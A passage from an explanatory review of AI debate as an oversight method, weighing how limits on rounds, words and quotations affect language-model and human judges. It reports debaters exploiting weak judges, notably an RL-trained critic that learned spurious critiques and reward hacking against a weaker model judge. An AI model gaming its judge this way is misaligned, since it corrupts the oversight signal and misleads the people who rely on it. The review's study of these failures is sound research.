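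In about a third of the bad scores, the main problem was that the judge had adopted the debate's framing of the essay. In another 17.5%, it was that the judge had accepted a spurious claim. Some of the harshness was unrelated to turns, because in 46 of the low scores the main problem was that the system treated name placeholders such as "@PERSON" as features of the writing. Still, a limit of one turn each did not protect this judge from misleading claims, and it left the advocate unable to correct them.

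### Other language-model studies

In a concurrent study with a less encouraging result about judges, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker language model as the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debater in Alice's role became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this reward hacking got worse.

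Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in the problems. In the study by Wells and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the easier dataset before training, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens because the problems were otherwise too easy. Kenton and colleagues regard their own setting, where the model still has much to learn, as more realistic. Limiting hidden reasoning differs from limiting critiques because it weakens a debater's thinking rather than restricting what the judge has to read.

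The two studies differed in their models, datasets and training methods, so their results don't isolate the effect of word limits. Both found that a critic will exploit a weak judge if it can. Kenton and colleagues had this problem in their preliminary runs, before they limited Bob's words.

Two other studies from 2026 tested debate without fully training the debaters. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They had a model write several versions of an argument and kept the one that scored best. Adding critic rounds improved accuracy, but optimising the critic this way added little. In *Debate helps weak judges reward stronger models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate between untrained models helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

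The condition that Elasky and colleagues found also gives a reason to limit rounds. A critic who can't recognise errors any better than the judge has nothing useful to add in an extra turn, but may still sway a biased judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the main benefit of debate comes later, during training. Their debaters started out slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems and then overtook it.

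Earlier experiments with language-model judges, such as the one by Khan and colleagues in 2024, set limits mostly to make comparisons fair. Debate helped in that experiment, where only the debaters could read the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study led by Kenton, looked at debates without such hidden information and had more mixed results. Those studies measured how much debate helped a judge, while the 2026 training experiments also show what happens to a format once the debaters have learned its weaknesses. A limit that seems generous with untrained models may be too loose after training.

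### How many rounds help

Many experiments that vary the number of rounds study group discussion rather than debate before a judge. In a group discussion, several models read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or vote. No model is rewarded for exposing another's error. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues that such discussions do no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of answers. The best number of rounds for discussion is a poor guide to the best number for judged debate, because an extra round gives models in a discussion another chance to copy each other but gives a debater another chance to reply.

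Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted a cheap way to decide whether a model's reply to a malicious request is harmful. A critic argues that the reply is unsafe, a defender offers a more innocent reading, and a judge gives a verdict. Qwen3-14B, a small model, plays all three roles.

Lin and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels. Their collection of 11,100 labelled replies covers 100 harmful goals and 12 ways of making the request, 11 of them methods for getting round a model's safety training. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

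κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, κ is (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The table shows the results for different numbers of rounds.

| Maximum rounds | Agreement with human labels (κ) | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
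| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the improvement between zero and three rounds. Agreement slips slightly after the third. Lin and colleagues conclude that overly long debates introduce noise and let errors build up.

The early improvement is much better supported than the later decline. κ fell by 0.011 from three rounds to five, and the results table has no error bars. It fell by 0.009 when the researchers kept three rounds but removed the step that chooses five safety topics for the debate. The drop after three rounds could easily be noise, so it is safer to conclude that the fourth and fifth rounds did not help than that they lowered κ.

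These round numbers are maximums, since a debate stopped early if the critic and defender agreed on the level of risk or if a new turn largely repeated an old one. This seems to have happened often, because going from three rounds to four added only 23 cents per 10,000 replies, compared with 73 cents for going from one to two. Raising the cap beyond three therefore probably affected only the debates that were still going, which may be the hardest cases. Stopping on agreement also makes the format less adversarial than a zero-sum debate, in which the debaters gain nothing by agreeing.

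Like adding rounds, using a stronger model improved the verdicts. GPT-4o reached a κ of 0.759 when it judged the replies without a debate, but this cost more than twice as much as the three-round debates. A designer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between a better judge and a longer debate.

The best number of rounds may also depend on the question. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), two teams of models argue about whether a news text is real or fake. One judge model summarises the debate, and five others score it for factual accuracy, reliability of sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. Each of the five divides seven points between the two sides, so the 35 points can't produce a tie.

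Han and colleagues tested one to six rounds on texts of different lengths. Four rounds worked best for texts of up to 100 words, five for 100 to 300 words, and six for 300 to 400 words. Longer texts usually contain more statements to check, so this pattern fits the theory of feature debate, in which a question that depends on more facts needs more claims.

However, the evidence for the pattern is thin. Each range of lengths had only 50 texts, so a single changed verdict moved accuracy by two percentage points. (The researchers tested the range from 100 to 300 words as two separate groups.) They also tried no number higher than six, so the longest texts might have benefited from more.

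Adding rounds also changed the types of turns in the debate. One-round debates had only an opening statement, and two-round debates had an opening and a closing. The three-round setting added a rebuttal, and the four-round setting added free debate. Only the five- and six-round settings added no new type of turn, just more free debate. An improvement from two rounds to three might therefore come from the rebuttal rather than the added length.

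Three of their formats had the same number of rounds, so comparing them shows how much other factors matter. The table gives F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is perfect, for one set of Chinese social media posts and one of English news texts.

| Format with four rounds | Chinese posts | English news |
|---|---|---|
| Two general-purpose debaters and one judge | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Full system, but with four rounds of open discussion | 80.0 | 78.6 |
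| Full system, with a set purpose for each round | 82.0 | 81.9 |

Giving each round its own purpose raised F1 by two to three points without adding rounds. The rest of the difference between the simplest format and the full system comes from other changes, including debaters with profiles suited to the topic and a panel of judges instead of a single judge.

Han and colleagues then changed the model at one stage of the debate at a time, on the English texts. Replacing GPT-4o as judge with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo lowered F1 by 6.9 points, while the stronger GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0. Changing the model that wrote the opening statements, rebuttals, free debate or closing statements had a smaller effect in both directions.

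## Limits on what human judges read and hear

Human judges also slightly favour longer arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read two short arguments for opposing answers to a question about a story. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of readers who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for right and wrong answers were similar in length. The format capped arguments at 500 characters, or about 85 words, so an argument that used all the space gained only about five percentage points over one that used half of it.

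This finding was a by-product of research on whether reading both sides helps people who have no time to read the story.

### One turn or two, with the story to hand

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for the answers the researchers assigned them. They backed each argument with one to three quotations of at most 250 characters. They earned a $0.10 bonus each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended.

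The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time. They worked under three conditions, with different questions in each. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On those, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had both sides' quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. On the other questions too, judges did best with the story and quotations and worst with the story alone.

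Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason. The typical judge finished in 57 seconds when the arguments were available, and pilot limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. Some judges didn't trust the arguments, and 21 of the 91 who answered a survey said they had ignored them. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

The two writers had also argued independently, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a second turn in which newly hired writers attacked the original arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers from a trial group of 32. They had up to five minutes per judgment and, as before, could look at the story. They could also abstain, and the scoring made abstaining the better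 choice for anyone less than 60% sure, or less than 75% sure in later rounds.

| Abstaining pays below | Judges saw the story and | Right, first turn | Wrong, first turn | Right, second turn | Wrong, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 72.2% | 20.7% |
| 75% | Quotations | 63.3% | 13.7% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
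| 75% | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 64.7% | 13.3% |

When judges did answer, neither the arguments nor the second turn made a statistically significant difference to their accuracy. Under the stricter rule, the share of right answers rose by about four percentage points after the second turn. But it also rose by more than three points for judges who saw only the new quotations, so the rebuttals added little.

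A limit on quotation doesn't help the judge check a claim that something is absent from the story, because no short quotation can prove it. One of the questions asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The honest side added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge has to search the story for them or notice that the other side hasn't quoted any mention of them.

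*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found a similar result with a language model judge, whose verdicts were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

### Debates with the story hidden

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY questions but never let the judge see the story. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. On each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions or tell a debater what still needed proving.

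The baseline was consultancy, in which a consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and was allowed twice as much text and twice as much quoted material as a debater. Across 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, the difference in accuracy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
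| New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies and were right more often. Consultants quoted more, but dishonest ones chose quotations that hid the truth and had no opponent to supply the missing evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained nothing in favour of the other answer.

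Under the scoring rule, which penalized judges for every extra round, the average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer a 50% probability would have scored −1, so by this measure judges did worse on average listening to a consultant than they would have done not listening at all.

The researchers chose their limits after informal trials. Shorter limits sometimes made it hard to argue coherently, and debaters didn't always use up longer ones. In the main experiment the two debaters together wrote 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available per round, so the limit probably constrained some of them. A higher limit would not have helped GPT-4, which argued in place of human debaters in some sessions. It supplied only 127 characters of new quotation per round in debates, and about a third of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

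A quarter of the mistaken judgments in human debates came after a single round. The published percentages are consistent with 24 mistaken debates in total, so a quarter would be six. This count leaves out the one-round debates that ended correctly, so it doesn't show whether short debates went wrong more often. Even a full comparison would be hard to interpret, because judges decided when to stop. They tend to answer easy questions correctly after a short debate and ask for more rounds when a question is confusing, so longer debates could have more errors even if every extra round helped. Only an experiment that sets the number of rounds at random could separate the effect of extra rounds from that of question difficulty.

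Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, which would set a minimum length instead of a cap. In their early trials, the debaters decided when to finish. Those debates also often ended too soon, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case already was.

### What differed besides length

The debates that worked averaged only 2.7 rounds and differed from the others in several ways, so these experiments don't establish that two turns are too few or that an open-ended debate is enough.

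Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their experiment and the two-turn experiment. The writers in the two-turn experiment knew that nobody would answer their rebuttals, while Michael and colleagues' debaters always had to expect another round, in which an opponent might answer a lie. Their judges could also ask questions. Because these judges had no access to the story, they had to rely on the debate. Someone who can skim the story may learn more from that than from the arguments.

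The experiments also differed in whether the same person argued throughout. In the two-turn experiment, a different writer wrote the rebuttal and had no commitments from the first turn to defend. In the later experiment, the same debater defended an answer from start to finish.

The most important difference between the studies may be what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with a condition in which judges already had quotations chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which only one side chose quotations. The first comparison showed almost no gain and the second a large one, as would be expected if most of debate's benefit comes from letting each side pick evidence. A group of judges who saw both debaters' quotations without the arguments would have tested this explanation, but the later experiment had no such group. If the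 explanation is right, debates that must be shortened to save the judge's time should lose commentary before quotations.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 judges whether 121 factual claims about COVID-19 were true. People have prior opinions on this subject, whereas hardly anyone has one about an obscure science fiction story. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them in each round. Consultancy also lasted three rounds.

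| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Each format had 448 sessions. Final accuracy was 15 points higher in debate than in consultancy among mainstream judges and just under 5 points higher among sceptical ones, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Much of the difference came from judges who started with the right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

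Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still poor. It was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

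The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues was similar, but its judges couldn't ask questions during the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. These changes are hard to compare because the consultancy group started higher. If the debate had only persuaded judges to drop their opinions and guess, the debate group's accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The final figure is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

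The same study also tested giving judges more time on a question after the debate. Small groups of judges read a debate, gave their answers, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate judgments looked more useful. Majority votes of grouped judges were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. These groups also started below 50%, so part of their gain has the same explanation as before. These results suggest that an overseer with a fixed number of hours of human attention might do better to have several people read a short debate separately than to have them discuss it at length.

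Both experiments fixed the number of turns at three, so neither shows whether two would have been enough or six would have been better. Psychologists have varied the number of arguments directly, but they have mostly measured persuasion. Readers can be persuaded of a falsehood, so inferring judge accuracy from those results requires further assumptions about which side benefits.

### Three arguments or nine

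In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new graduation exam. According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, some students read that the exam would start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. The first group had a reason to read carefully because they might have to take the exam.

| Students | Nine strong arguments instead of three | Nine weak arguments instead of three |
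|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | More persuaded | More persuaded |
| Likely to be affected | More persuaded | Less persuaded |

Students with little at stake seem to have taken a large number of arguments as a sign of a good case. In *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe this as a shortcut that makes long messages more persuasive than short ones, and they expect people who use it to hardly notice how good the arguments are.

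In an earlier experiment, reported in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more after six. Those who didn't expect to discuss it were unaffected by the number and changed their minds more if they liked the speaker. Both experiments found that careful readers respond to additional good arguments, but the results for careless readers differed, perhaps because nine arguments look more impressive than six or because the topics were different.

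When judges read carefully, a higher cap on claims helps the honest side if it has more strong arguments, while a dishonest side that fills its space with weak ones loses support. Careless judges are more of a problem because either side can win their support by making more points. A cap removes that advantage if both sides use their full allowance, since a judge who only counts points will then find a tie.

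In one of Shu and Carlson's (2014) experiments, SmartCompany reports, people read an advertisement for a new shampoo that made between one and six claims. Three claims left a better impression than one or two, and four or more left a worse impression than three. The decline disappeared when people had to memorise a seven-digit number at the same time, apparently because they were too busy to be suspicious. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* adds that this pattern doesn't hold when the audience believes the source has no motive to persuade.

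The effect might be expected in debates, since an attentive judge who knows that both debaters want to win meets both conditions. If it occurs there, it would hurt someone like Nora, whose case for the used car consists of ten small signs, because her mother might grow suspicious at the fourth. But the evidence that three is a general limit is mixed. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the effect only among consumers who weren't picturing the product.

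Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes three further experiments in which persuasion didn't peak at three claims. In the first, 369 people read either three or nine reasons to buy a brand of iced coffee. Those who read nine had a slightly better opinion of the coffee but were no more interested in trying it. In the second, with 374 people, ten positive restaurant reviews by the same person were no more persuasive than one. In the third, 969 people saw between one and ten reviews, and ten were again no more persuasive than one.

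In all three, a longer list made the writer seem both more expert and more biased. Catapano argues that the two impressions roughly cancelled out, and that writers start to look biased once they exceed what is normal for the setting. Most readers expected one review per person, and even a second made the writer look more biased. If that is right, a debate format can influence what looks excessive. When the rules invite six claims from each side, six is normal, so a judge has less reason to see it as a sign of bias than in an advertisement.

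Catapano also describes an experiment much more like a debate. People imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution, and one, four or seven from the defence. The more arguments the prosecution made, the guiltier the defendant seemed, and extra arguments for the defence had the opposite effect. Unequal limits would therefore bias a verdict. Ratings of guilt can't show whether raising both limits together brings jurors closer to the truth.

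### Weak points among strong ones

People often draw a weaker conclusion from a relevant fact when irrelevant facts accompany it. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Weak arguments can similarly make strong ones less persuasive to readers who care about the topic, although early experiments gave conflicting results.

The judge in a feature debate adds up the strength of the evidence, so an irrelevant fact adds zero and causes no dilution. A judge who averages would behave very differently. In the earlier example, Nora has ten signs of strength 0.5 that the car is sound, and Sam has two of strength 2 that it is faulty. Suppose their mother starts at even odds and her log-odds are the average strength of Nora's points minus the average strength of Sam's. The table shows the probability she would give to the car being sound.

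| Claims per side | Adding judge | Averaging judge, Sam must use every turn | Averaging judge, Sam may stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% | 18% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 73% | 52% | 18% |

If Sam may stop after his two strong points, Nora can't win under any cap, because more signs of the same strength don't raise her average. If he has to keep talking, his remarks about the upholstery lower his own average, and their mother ends up close to even. For a judge who averages this way, whether debaters may stop early matters more than the cap.

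Real judges probably fall somewhere between adding and averaging. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the share of judges who chose an answer rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional quotation, which looks more like adding. But no argument had more than three quotations, and the writers chose how many to use, so they may have used more for answers that the story supported better.

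### What court limits could show

Courts limit the length of written briefs and sometimes the hours of a trial, but comparing long cases with short ones would not measure the effect of these limits. Lawyers write more in difficult cases, and courts may allow them extra pages or time, so long cases could have more errors even if the extra length prevented some.

A limit can also change which disputes reach a judge. Michael and colleagues mention the common criticism that adversarial trials can become so long and expensive that defendants accept plea bargains instead. A court that shortened its trials might therefore hear cases that would previously have ended in a bargain, and its error rate could change even if judges decided each case as before. A useful study would need similar cases that faced different limits for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, and later evidence, such as DNA,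 of which verdicts were right.
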